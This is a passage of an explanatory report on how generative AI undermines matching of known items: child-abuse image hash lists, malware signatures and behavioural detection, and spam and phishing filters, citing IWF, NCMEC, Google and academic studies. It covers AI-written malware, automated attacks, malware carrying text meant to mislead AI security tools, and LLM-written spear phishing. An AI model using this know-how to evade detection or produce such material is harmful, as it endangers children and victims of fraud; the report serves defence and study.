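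Matching against the list is more reliable before an image is altered. In *Generative AI Model Providers*, the IWF offers its list to AI companies so they can block known images that users upload to their tools. Such uploads are common. Besides the 145,000 reports about people altering or engaging with abuse files, NCMEC received more than 30,000 in 2025 about users who uploaded a file and typed instructions in an attempt to generate CSAM. Some of those files may have been ordinary pictures of children, which no list contains. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can also avoid these checks altogether.

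A new synthetic image of a real child doesn't match anything on the list, even if the list holds hundreds of photographs of that child, because the usual fingerprints don't record who is in a picture. Human analysts can sometimes tell that such an image is synthetic, but according to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), this is often only because they know the victim and know that the scene never happened.

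Children can sometimes get a faked image of themselves added to a matching list early. Report Remove received 420 reports about images that children believed were fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. These figures include ordinary photo editing as well as AI. Take It Down also accepts generated images. If a child reports a picture before it spreads, platforms can block nearly all later copies, but the child has to know that the picture exists. The IWF cites a study by UNICEF, Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT in which at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries disclosed that someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes within the past year, and most of those pictures probably never reached a hotline.

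A fully synthetic image shows no actual child, so nobody can recognise the victim or report a picture of themselves. A user or an analyst has to find the image before it can be added to a list of known images. The list can then help detect copies, but a match doesn't establish whether the image is illegal where the platform operates. British law prohibits all such images. In the United States, federal prosecutors have to rely on obscenity law when no real child appears, and the law varies among European Union countries.

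The IWF deals with part of this problem by keeping two lists. Generated images that people could not distinguish from photographs go on its main hash list, and cartoon-style or obviously computer-made ones go on a separate list. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* records that its analysts found 4,586 realistic generated images in 2025 and 81 non-photographic ones.

### How much the IWF has found

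In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 in 2024. The IWF reports this as a 26,385% increase, which is so large mainly because the 2024 count was so low. The videos also became more realistic. Analysts describe those they saw in 2024 as jerky and easy to recognise as artificial, and they now regard realistic full-motion video as commonplace.

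The combined total of images and videos was 14% higher in 2025 than in 2024, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). This implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. If the IWF counted both years in the same way, the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025 while the number of videos rose sharply.

The number of images then rose again. The IWF assessed 6,310 in the first half of 2026, about 40% more than the 4,586 from all of 2025, as the news outlet bdnews24 reported in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). The 2025 total of 8,029 also includes videos, but the article gives no video count for 2026.

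The IWF's annual counts are a poor measure of how much offenders produce. The IWF counts what the public reports and what its own analysts find, so one large collection on one forum can noticeably change a total of a few thousand.

In 2025, AI-generated images still made up only 1% of the child sexual abuse images that IWF analysts recorded (4,586 of 449,298). On these figures, image generators can account for only a small part of the new material that matching misses, and newly taken photographs account for more of it.

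The true share may be higher, because analysts record an item as AI-generated only when its source or its metadata (information stored with the file) shows that it is. They count a realistic image without such evidence as a photograph. This mistake becomes easier to make as image quality improves. Many generated images used to look glossy and airbrushed, but analysts now also see grainy, badly lit ones that resemble amateur snapshots. The IWF also can't see what people keep on their own computers or exchange through encrypted services. Its 1% is therefore closer to a minimum for the images it assessed than to an estimate for the whole internet.

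### What NCMEC's AI-related reports contain

NCMEC's figures look far larger. It received 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some link to generative AI, up from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) divides the 2025 reports as follows:

| Subject of the reports | Number of reports |
|---|---:|
| Amazon's reports on its AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Users altering or manipulating a CSAM file with AI tools, without text prompts | more than 145,000 |
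| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | more than 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and text prompts | more than 30,000 |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based grooming | more than 3,000 |

The numbers add up to about 1.43 million, which leaves some 70,000 reports unexplained.

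Only the category with 7,000 reports clearly concerns finished AI-generated images, and it makes up about 0.5% of the total. The training-data reports concern material that companies collected from elsewhere, and Amazon told Senator Grassley that it had retracted nearly all of those it had filed after human review. Reports about attempts don't show that the tool produced anything, and reports about chats may not involve images. One report can also contain many files, so even the number of relevant reports would not tell us the number of images.

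NCMEC gives a narrower figure of more than 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI CSAM, which is the sum of the categories with 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000 reports. This figure is a better guide to misuse of AI tools than 1.5 million, but four-fifths of it comes from the 145,000 reports that NCMEC elsewhere describes as users employing AI to "engage or alter" an abuse file. Some of those users may have uploaded an old photograph and received no output.

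The same misunderstanding affects the total for the first half of 2025, when Kale and colleagues write that NCMEC received more than 440,000 reports "of AI-generated material." Amazon submitted 380,000 of those reports, none of which concerned generated images, and the rest probably had the same mixture of attempts, uploads and unclear cases as the full-year figures. Kale and colleagues also compare the 440,000 with 7,000 reports in 2023 and 2024, but NCMEC's totals for those years add up to about 72,000. The increase was therefore about sixfold, not sixtyfold, and most of it came from Amazon's scan.

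NCMEC staff classified 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025. This count is a better measure because people examined the files. Even if staff had labelled all of them in 2025, they would have made up only about 1% of the files labelled that year, which is close to the IWF's share, though NCMEC's analysts presumably also mistake some realistic AI-generated images for photographs.

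Over the same three years, companies marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, although NCMEC added a box for this purpose to its reporting form in October 2023. NCMEC's staff classified about 14 times as many files as AI-generated.

### Generated images that people share again

Companies that subscribe to the IWF's hash list can block copies of a listed generated image without determining whether a camera or a model produced it. At most one in 40 of the 317,101 entries the IWF added in 2025 was for AI-generated material, so these images place little strain on the list itself.

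The IWF finds that offenders share this material on mainstream websites and hidden forums, often next to photographs of abuse, and that some people advertise it for sale. In February 2025 Europol, the European Union's police agency, supported an operation against a group that distributed fully AI-generated CSAM. Police in 19 countries identified 273 suspects. When that many people exchange the same files, a list of known files can stop many copies if they pass through a service that checks for them.

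The number of copies the lists stop is harder to determine, because the IWF's annual figures count the images its analysts assess and exclude copies that platforms block afterwards. Some users' habits also make the same image less likely to recur. Analysts have seen people generate large sets of images of one child, and each sufficiently different picture needs its own entry. They have also found subscription sites where customers generate images for themselves, many of which nobody else may ever see.

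### Lists of abusive model files

A list of abusive model files needs far fewer entries than a list of the images they can produce, which are practically unlimited in number. On one forum the IWF examined in December 2025, users could download 202 models adapted to produce CSAM, including some that reproduce the likeness of known victims.

Civitai stores fingerprints of models it has removed, and another company in Thorn's progress reports uses a list from Thorn to block models. Britain has made it illegal to adapt or distribute models designed to generate abuse material, according to bdnews24. This gives companies operating there another reason to check for such models.

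These lists use cryptographic hashes, so they miss slightly changed models. A model file consists largely of numbers set during training, often billions of them, and changing one changes the hash but makes practically no difference to the images. Such changes can happen without any intent to evade the list, because people who work with open-weight models routinely adapt and combine one another's files, and each new version needs its own entry.

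With pictures, perceptual hashing solves this problem because software can measure whether two images look alike. For models, the relevant similarity is whether they produce similar images, which is much harder to measure. Kale and colleagues discuss techniques for recognising a copied model by comparing its outputs with those of the original. But a host often doesn't know which original to use, and generating CSAM for the comparison would be illegal in the United States. Another technique looks for differences inside the models, but researchers have hardly tried it on image generators, and least of all on the small add-on files that offenders often use.

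Obtaining entries is also difficult because someone has to find the abusive models, which can mean visiting hidden sites devoted to child abuse, with the legal risks and psychological strain. A host's list works best at keeping abusive models off public sites, where people without contacts among offenders would look for them.

### Finding children in danger

Matching gives investigators useful information even when it finds no match. If a picture matches a known image, somebody has already examined it, and the police may have identified the child. If it doesn't match, the abuse may still be going on. NCMEC therefore uses matching to direct its analysts towards newer imagery. In 2025 it escalated more than 53,000 reports as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

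Generated images make the absence of a match less informative. An unmatched image may now show a child who needs help today, a fabricated scene of a survivor whom police found years ago, or no real person at all. Investigators have to determine which before they know how urgent the case is.

Investigators have a harder time identifying victims when someone has used AI to alter a photograph of real abuse. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) points out that such edits can remove or obscure details that show who the child is and where the abuse happened. The picture may then look synthetic even though the child and the abuse are real.

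A simple example with invented numbers shows how generated images can delay investigators. Suppose investigators have 1,000 unmatched photographs, of which 50 each show a different child in present danger. They find one such child for every 20 pictures they examine. If 1,000 realistic generated images are added, they have to examine 40 pictures for each child, and the same staff take twice as long to reach all 50. Software that removes 90% of the generated images but wrongly discards 2% of the real photographs would spare them 900 generated pictures, but on average it would also discard the photograph of one of the 50 children.

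This risk helps explain why companies label so few files as AI-generated. Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that companies may lack the time or the metadata, and may also worry about calling a picture synthetic when a child could be in immediate danger. Not labelling the picture protects that child but creates more work for NCMEC and the police.

The IWF warns that some children could go unnoticed and that police could spend time on synthetic cases. It doesn't measure how many hours investigators lose or how many rescues come late. AI material makes up around 1% of the images it records, so the average delay may still be modest. But the extra work comes mainly from new, unmatched images, where the share of AI material could be considerably higher.

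Police can't set a picture aside just because they know AI produced it. NCMEC counted more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. An investigator may still have to find the child and ask who made the picture.

In countries that treat synthetic images more leniently, a defendant can also claim that an authentic photograph of abuse came from an AI model, and prosecutors then have to prove that it didn't. The IWF says such arguments are still limited in CSAM cases, though courts already encounter disputes over other kinds of synthetic media.

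## Malware

Antivirus companies faced constantly changing files long before language models could write code. They learned to match looser features of a file, and then to watch what programs do when they run. Language models weaken file matching much more than they weaken behaviour monitoring.

### Hashes, signatures, rules and fuzzy hashes

Antivirus programs use cryptographic hashes to recognise exact copies of malicious files, so this method tolerates no change at all.

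A byte signature covers only a short, distinctive part of a malicious program, so changes elsewhere in the file don't affect the match. A given 16-byte sequence would almost never appear in random data, since there are 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities. But real programs aren't random, and many contain the same borrowed code, so analysts have to choose bytes that harmless programs lack.

Pattern rules combine several clues. Analysts often write them in YARA, a language for describing files. A rule might flag any file that is smaller than one megabyte and contains at least three of five listed phrases. A new version of the malware that drops two of the phrases still matches. Rules can also describe a coding style rather than a specific program. The security company Arctic Wolf searched malware collections using YARA rules it wrote for traces that language models leave in code, such as emoji, tutorial-style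 comments and stray citation marks from web searches.

Fuzzy hashes measure how much two files have in common. A well-known one is ssdeep, which Jesse Kornblum released in 2006:

1. The software cuts the file into pieces wherever a run of bytes meets a set condition. Since the contents determine the cuts, inserting a few bytes usually disturbs only the piece around them.
2. It hashes each piece and keeps one character per piece, which gives a string of a few dozen characters.
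3. To compare two files, it counts the edits needed to turn one string into the other and converts the result into a score from 0 to 100.

If an author edits five of a file's 50 pieces, the other 45 characters of its fuzzy hash stay the same, and the two versions still score as similar. A fuzzy hash therefore tolerates small changes anywhere, including in the bytes a signature depends on, but much of the file must stay the same. If someone rewrites nearly everything but keeps the listed phrases, a pattern rule will still match but a fuzzy hash will not. None of these methods reliably recognises a program written from scratch to do the same job.

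### Self-changing malware before AI

Around 1990, virus writers began to release programs that changed their appearance with every copy. Within a couple of years, a toolkit let others add this feature to their viruses. Antivirus companies responded by briefly running suspicious files inside a simulated computer, where many viruses restored their original code and an ordinary signature could match it.

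Later viruses rewrote the working code itself, so scanners had no constant original to find. By the 2000s some criminals' servers were giving each visitor a different version of the same program. This helps explain why Li and colleagues found that most known malware files appeared on only one machine. By 2015 antivirus companies had added behavioural monitoring and cloud services that rate a file by how common it is and where it came from.

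Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it is a virus. Every detector must therefore miss some viruses, raise some false alarms or leave some files undecided.

### What language models add

Older mutation tools applied a fixed set of changes, which often left traces that analysts could write a signature for. A language model can rewrite a program from its description, with a different structure or in a different programming language. The cheap variants Hortea and colleagues produced this way still shared enough structure for one signature to match them.

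A language model can also supply code while the malware is running. The file on the victim's computer contains a request to a model, and the harmful commands arrive later. A scanner that examines the file before it runs has less to match, and the commands may differ between runs.

Criminals now use generative models widely. Kaspersky's experts report that language models write substantial portions of malicious software (Gadget, *AI advances malware threat*, 2026). Arctic Wolf's rules picked out 22,331 files between February 2025 and February 2026. About 8% of the samples contained code to contact a language model at run time, mostly for simple tasks such as choosing names or writing messages.

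Arctic Wolf reports that signature-based antivirus products had not flagged 39% of the files when it collected them, which shows that a lot of AI-written code looks unlike anything on signature lists. The 39% is not a miss rate for working malware, for two reasons. The rules selected files for signs of AI authorship, and some of the programs could not run because they relied on components the model had invented, so failing to flag them put no one at risk.

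Unit 42 found weaker evidence that AI speeds up the production of variants. Most of the 12 AI-linked samples that reached its customers' computers were versions of the FunkSec ransomware. Unit 42 counted seven versions compiled within six days and took this pace as a sign of AI assistance. But the versions shared one codebase, and a programmer could also produce seven builds of the same program in a week without AI.

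### PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described five malicious programs with AI features:

| Program | Role of the language model | Status according to Google |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the program's own code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writes ransomware scripts at run time | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that collect documents and system details | Observed in operations |
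| QUIETVAULT | Searches an infected computer for more passwords and keys | Observed in operations |
| FRUITSHELL | None, but the program contains text meant to mislead AI-based security tools | Observed in operations |

PROMPTFLUX is the clearest example of malware designed to evade signatures. It asks Google's Gemini model for new versions of its own code, and one variant was designed to rewrite the whole program every hour. However, its developers had switched off the self-updating function in the samples Google examined and had capped the number of requests to Gemini. Google concluded that the program was still in development or testing and could not compromise a victim's device or network, and it disabled the accounts and other assets connected to the malware.

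In June 2025, Google found APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, using malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program posed as an image generator while it obtained commands from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model, through the model-hosting company Hugging Face. It then ran the commands and sent stolen files to the attackers' server. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

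PROMPTSTEAL, the program that worked in these 2025 cases, used new commands but did not rewrite itself, so its file could still recur and be added to a list of known malware. The self-rewriting program didn't work.

### Google's findings in 2026

By May 2026, hackers were using AI to vary their malware's code in real attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) links two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, to suspected Russian operations against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain large amounts of filler code, probably written by a language model to make the programs look harmless. In CANFAIL, the model left comments saying that certain blocks served no purpose. The attackers generated this code before the attack, so copies of a finished file can still match a hash or signature.

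The same Google report examines PROMPTSPY, an Android program that sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini and receives instructions on where to tap. Its actions are therefore less predictable than those of a fixed script. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY on its Play store, and calls the use of AI to disguise malware "often experimental".

In a less sophisticated case, the security company Huntress recovered an AI-written script from a break-in on June 3, 2026. The script listed the users, computers and groups on the victim's network. It was titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED" and still contained a placeholder server name. No existing signature matched the script because it was a one-off. But the rest of the attack followed a familiar pattern, according to SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026).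 The intruder logged in with stolen credentials, copied tools to a common folder, ran the script and took data out through legitimate cloud tools.

Google's September report still described the attackers' advantage as time saved on research and coding, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that in November Google described what its analysts believe to be the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. A system that Google named exploit_agent used several AI agents to study newly published software fixes, write attacks on the flaws and carry them out without human involvement. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets.

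An attack on a newly disclosed flaw has no signature at first, so this kind of automation shortens the time defenders have to write one. Many attempts fail, though. After the makers of PHP, a programming language common on websites, fixed two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most didn't work and were probably AI-generated. Google also found that the automated tools favoured speed over stealth and left obvious traces, which gives behavioural monitoring more to detect.

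### The sceptics' case

Several security specialists thought the coverage of Google's 2025 findings exaggerated the danger. Tony Gee, a consultant interviewed by O’Flaherty (2025) in *AI Autopsy*, called the discoveries "pretty minor". Gee cited the researcher Marcus Hutchins's argument that PROMPTFLUX contained no method for avoiding antivirus software and only asked Gemini for one, which Gemini couldn't provide.

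David Sancho of Trend Micro added that a program that depends on an outside model has an extra point of failure. Google had already disabled the access keys in the programs it found, so new infections could no longer obtain code. Every copy of a program can use the same key, even if the rest of the code varies. About 7% of Arctic Wolf's samples had such keys written into them.

O'Flaherty reports that more than a third of leading scanners recognised PROMPTLOCK and more than half recognised QUIETVAULT. Those figures are less reassuring than sceptics suggest, because nearly two-thirds of the scanners may have missed PROMPTLOCK and nearly half may have missed QUIETVAULT. However, scanning a file in an online service doesn't test all the protection a product provides when the file runs on a customer's computer.

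Unit 42's sample collection supports the sceptics more strongly. Most of the 405 items were research demonstrations, files that companies had submitted to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with an AI product's name attached. Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026) summarises another Unit 42 investigation, which examined a password-stealing program whose calls to an OpenAI model did nothing useful. The researchers called this "AI theater". According to Unit 42, Andy Piazza, its senior director of threat intelligence, said later in 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had still not reached a level that required organisations to redesign their defences.

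Hutchins's objection has held up less well, since it depended on what one model could do in 2025, and attackers have since used AI-written code and automated whole attacks. The narrower claim about self-rewriting malware is still sound on this evidence, because none of these cases involves a program that escaped detection by repeatedly changing its own code on victims' computers.

### Detecting programs by what they do

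Behavioural detection looks for harmful actions instead of known files. Products differ in the details, but the usual process has four stages:

1. **Record.** Software on each computer logs events, such as one program starting another, opening files, changing what runs at startup or contacting an internet address.
2. **Compare.** The system checks these events against known attack patterns and against what is normal for that program, user and organisation. A backup program may read thousands of documents every night. A recipe app has no reason to.
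3. **Score.** Each unusual event adds to a total. With invented numbers, an unfamiliar publisher might add 20 points, starting a scripting tool 30 and reading saved passwords 40.
4. **Block or escalate.** Above a high score, say 80, the software stops the program. A middling score goes to an analyst, who can look at the context and disconnect the computer if necessary.

One of Unit 42's cases shows how the evidence accumulates. A fake recipe-finding app called Recipe Lister reached more than 50 organisations. It carried a valid digital signature from a company, so the first checks treated it as legitimate. The monitoring system then detected that hardly any other software in the organisation came from that signer and that the file's contents looked almost random, which suggests compressed or encrypted code. The system blocked the app after an automated test in an isolated environment classified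 it as malware. Unit 42 found no protected computer on which the app ran successfully. Most products combine evidence about a program's behaviour with evidence about the file itself, such as its random-looking contents.

New malware often has to perform the same actions as older malware. A program that steals documents must find them, read them and send them somewhere. Ransomware must change large numbers of files. When Arctic Wolf ran AI-written samples in its laboratory, they left traces at several stages, such as when they started scripts, scheduled tasks, or contacted a control server. PROMPTSTEAL's commands could vary from run to run, but they still gathered documents into one place for sending.

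Calls to a model service are another sign of malware. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Malware Now Actively Deployed, Says Google*, Cory Michal of the security company AppOmni recommends watching for unexpected traffic to services such as Gemini, Hugging Face or OpenAI, along with unusual scripts and new processes. Sancho gives the same advice, but only for networks where nobody otherwise uses Gemini. In an office where staff use AI tools all day, such a call means little by itself. QUIETVAULT used AI tools that the victim had already installed, and exploit_agent worked partly with models running on the attackers' own hardware. File access and contact with control servers are therefore more dependable signs.

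However, harmless programs perform many of the same actions. An administrator may have good reason to run a script much like the one Huntress found. The stolen login and the sequence of events made that script suspicious, and a monitoring system can use those clues only if it has recorded them.

Detecting malware by its behaviour also gives it time to act. AVLab's *Recent Results in September 2025* (2025) reports a test of 15 products on 401 malicious files. On average, each file made 21 harmful changes to Windows when it ran, and the products took 24 seconds to deal with an infection. That may be soon enough to save most files from encryption but too late to stop the program from sending out a password.

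### Error rates in independent tests

AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing laboratory, tested 20 products against internet threats between February and May 2026 and checked each for false alarms, as it explains in AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026). Results for two of them appear in a forum discussion, *AV-Comparatives Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026*. The test used 400 malicious cases:

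| Product | Cases blocked | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Microsoft Defender | 99% | 4 | 0 |
| ESET Home Essentials | 98.5% | 6 | 2 |

The difference between the products is too small to mean much. If the 400 cases were a random sample of threats, four misses would be consistent with a true miss rate from about 0.3% to 2.5%. Calculating a false positive rate from the false alarm counts would require the number of harmless items tested.

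These scores also combine all of a product's defences. A separate AV-Comparatives test from March 2026 comes closer to isolating behavioural detection, because it scans files first and then runs those that the scan missed. According to another forum discussion, *AV-Comparatives Consumer Malware Protection Test March 2026*, Panda's product detected 56.1% of malicious files offline and 88.2% online. After the remaining files were run, its total protection rate was 99.17%.

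Of every 10,000 malicious files, 1,180 got past the online scan, and the product stopped about 1,097 of those (93%) when they ran. Behavioural monitoring probably accounts for most of this, though other checks at launch may have contributed. The 56.1% offline figure also reflects more than signatures, because offline scans use general rules about suspicious features. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) notes that some products may apply these rules more aggressively without a connection.

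Panda's product also raised 54 false alarms, counted across the whole product and not only its behavioural part. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test* (2026) warns that any vendor can easily get a high detection score by accepting more false alarms. The laboratory counts several false alarms from the same application as one, so the number of harmless files affected may be higher.

Suppose an organisation's 10,000 computers each start 200 programs a day, and the monitoring system wrongly flags one harmless start in 100,000. Analysts would receive 20 false alarms a day.

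It is unclear whether any of the AV-Comparatives samples were AI-generated. The scores cover all the malware tested, so they give no separate detection rate for AI-written programs. The *Security Evaluation Test Report* (2026) from SE Labs, another testing company, describes its samples for April to June 2026 as a mixture of threats then live on the internet and targeted attacks using well-established techniques. These samples may well include AI-written code, but they don't isolate it. Unit 42 and Arctic Wolf did examine AI-linked malware specifically, but they tested their own companies' products only against malicious files, so their results can't show how many harmless programs the same settings would block.

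## Spam and phishing

For more than two decades, mail services have detected spam partly by counting copies, because spammers sent nearly the same message to huge numbers of people. A language model can write a different message for each recipient, leaving no copies to count. Filters can still look for the links, servers and requests that a campaign reuses.

### Counting copies

The Distributed Checksum Clearinghouses (DCC) are a network of servers that mail operators have used since the winter of 2000–2001 to compare the messages they receive. Rhyolite Software's *Distributed Checksum Clearinghouses* describes the process:

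1. The receiving mail system computes several short fingerprints of a message, called checksums, and sends them to a DCC server.
2. The DCC server adds the message to its totals and replies with the number of recipients that mail systems have reported for each checksum.
3. If a total is above a threshold that the mail system's operator has chosen, and the sender isn't on a list of approved bulk senders, the mail system can log, reject or discard the message.

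DCC servers also exchange the checksums of bulk mail, so copies that arrive at different companies count towards the same total.

An exact checksum would change whenever a spammer inserted the recipient's name, so the main DCC checksums are fuzzy, meaning they leave out parts of a message that commonly vary between copies. Rhyolite has revised them several times as spam changed. They don't work on very short messages, according to Rhyolite Software's *Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC) Frequently Answered Questions*.

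O'Reilly's *Distributed Checksum Filtering* explains that two similar networks, Razor and Pyzor, exchange checksums only for spam. They do known-item matching in the usual sense. DCC counts all mail, so nobody has to confirm that a message is harmful. But a newsletter with 100,000 subscribers also gets a high count, so recipients have to approve the bulk mail they want. Rhyolite estimates that if 80% of all mail is spam and DCC flags 70% of all mail, it detects 88% of spam. That is correct only if none of the flagged messages are newsletters people asked for.

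Counting copies works well against large campaigns because DCC can stop every copy that arrives after the total passes the threshold. If every recipient gets a different text, each total stays at one and DCC stops nothing. In *Analysis and prevention of AI-based phishing email attacks*, Eze and Shamir (2024) argue that generative AI makes scam emails harder to detect because it replaces one text with many.

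### Filters that learn the vocabulary of spam

Other early filters looked for hand-picked keywords. Around 2000, researchers began training filters on mail that people had sorted into spam and legitimate messages. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues compared the two approaches in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*.

A naive Bayesian filter is a trained filter that compares how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Suppose that "prize" appears in 5% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate messages, a ratio of 50. "Meeting" appears in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate messages, a ratio of 0.1. If half of all mail is spam, the odds that a message containing both words is spam are 1 × 50 × 0.1 = 5, or five to one. Real filters combine many more words. The method is "naive" because it treats each word as independent evidence, although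 words such as "prize" and "winner" tend to appear together.

Unlike a checksum, this calculation can identify a message that nobody has sent before. It works because the language of spam is, as *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* puts it, "a distinctive genre". But a fake seminar invitation written in the same words as a real one has ratios close to 1, which give the filter almost no evidence either way. Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, found that a filter of this type missed many old spam messages after a language model reworded them.

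Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2026), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, cite evidence of a similar weakness in other older methods. Detectors trained on existing email collections lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy when tested on AI-generated mail. AI writing may not account for the whole drop, because most widely used collections date from before 2010 and ordinary email has also changed since then.

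### Personal messages at bulk prices

Spammers used to send everyone the same text because writing to people individually took too long. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) took about 34 minutes to manually research one person and write a suitable email. Their automated system did both for about four cents.

They then sent emails to 101 volunteers from universities, whom they divided at random into four groups:

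| Type of email | Share of recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---:|
| Reworked ordinary spam (control) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated, with text by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% |
| Automated, with human corrections | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the automated emails could plausibly be from 35% to 71%. The volunteers had also agreed to receive targeted marketing emails and had stated their field of work, which helped the system find the right person.

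The tie between AI and experts is weaker evidence than it appears. The experts wrote one message to suit many researchers, while the AI system tailored each message to its recipient. A formatting error also changed how the link looked in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of those 11 recipients clicked. That leaves about five clicks among the other 13, or 38%.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) found lower click rates in a much larger experiment, with test emails sent to 7,741 employees of a German university. The click rate was about 10.0% for AI-personalised emails, compared with 3.9% for generic ones and 24.2% for 100 emails that a researcher had personalised by hand. The university had warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and the researchers used small open-weight models. Both experiments used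 models weaker than today's best, so current models could probably achieve higher click rates.

Whether attackers can profitably evade filters that count copies depends more on the cost of each email than on the exact click rate. Heiding and colleagues assume that 2.35% of clicks lead to a successful attack, which brings in $136. At their 54% click rate, the average email would earn about $1.72. At the 10% rate from the German university, it would earn 32 cents, still several times the roughly five cents it costs to produce and send. Writing a different text for every recipient would therefore pay for itself. However, the 2.35% comes from online marketing and may be far off for fraud. The calculation also leaves out the cost of building the system, which the researchers estimate at about $16,000.

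### Tests of existing mail filters

Opara, Modesti and Golightly (2025), in *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, tested three large mail services with 63 phishing emails that GPT-4o had written. Teesside University, where they work, published these results, which include a separate test with legitimate AI-written emails:

| Service | AI-written phishing blocked | Legitimate AI-written mail flagged as spam |
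|---|---:|---:|
| Yahoo | 90% | 58–66% |
| Gmail | 14% | Not given |
| Outlook | 4% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that current filters sacrifice security to avoid false alarms. This fits Outlook but not Yahoo, which flagged most of the legitimate messages. If one AI-written email in 100 were phishing, Yahoo's filter would flag between 64 and 73 harmless emails for every phishing email it caught. Mail services also consider a sender's history, so the results may partly reflect the accounts that sent the test messages.

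With 63 emails, Yahoo's 90% is consistent with a true rate of about 81% to 96%. The gap between Yahoo and the other two is too large to be due to chance, but the services may have changed their filters since early 2025.

*Profiler* (2022) cites Google's report of 99.9% accuracy in blocking spam and phishing. Gmail's 14% is compatible with that figure, which covers the whole mail stream, most of which resembles earlier mail. A filter can miss nearly all of a rare new type of message with hardly any effect on its overall accuracy.

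Czybik and colleagues also tested their emails on the university's commercial spam filter, which flagged one of 3,949. However, the emails linked to a harmless training page, and a filter that checks where links go might flag more emails in a real attack with malicious links.

### A detector based on writing style

The Teesside researchers built their own detector, which ignores links and senders and measures 60 features of the writing, including the number of commands such as "click" or "verify", sentence complexity, and the use of first-person pronouns. They tested four machine-learning methods. The best was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and classified 96% of the emails correctly. Its AUC was 99%, meaning it would score a randomly chosen phishing email higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one 99% of the time.

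Such a detector could help with phishing emails that contain no link, but this result doesn't show how it would perform in an inbox. All the phishing emails came from one model, and the researchers describe the dataset as small. Phishing is also much rarer in an inbox than in the test. If one email in 1,000 was phishing and the detector misclassified 4% of phishing emails and 4% of legitimate ones, about 98% of its warnings would be false.

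The experiment also does not show how well the detector would work if criminals changed their style in response, or as ordinary writing changes. Honest companies already use AI to write their mail, and their password reminders contain many commands. *How ChatGPT upended email*, from teiss, reports that AI-typical wording has become more common in email since ChatGPT appeared, and suggests that people writing in a second language may be one reason. A detector that partly recognises AI writing would flag more harmless messages as such wording spreads.

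For the same reason, we can't use this trend to estimate how much real spam is AI-written. We would have to separate spam from ordinary mail and then identify which spam messages were AI-written, but a polished message may contain no reliable sign of who wrote it.

### Language models as filters

A general-purpose language model can read an email and judge whether it looks suspicious. Heiding and colleagues tested this on 363 phishing and 18 legitimate emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. It caught all of the AI-written phishing. All ten of its misses were among the 53 everyday phishing emails, of which it caught 81%.

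The absence of false alarms on only 18 legitimate emails is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate. A model that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate mail would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 18. The 97.25% figure also depends heavily on the model. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of the AI-written emails from the experiment with volunteers, and wrongly flagged two of the 18 legitimate ones.

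Claude often gave the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, so its score doesn't measure how well a model can judge the text alone. The AI-written emails also had much in common, because the researchers generated them with the same instructions. Emails from many unrelated criminals would probably vary more.

These models date from 2024. Toth and colleagues tested the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro on 23,100 emails, which they made by collecting 3,300 real messages and having a model write six variants of each. They ran the test once with only the subject and text, and once with the sender, links and attachment names as well:

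| Result for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Subject and text only | With sender, links and attachments |
|---|---:|---:|
| Phishing classified as legitimate | 33 | 13 |
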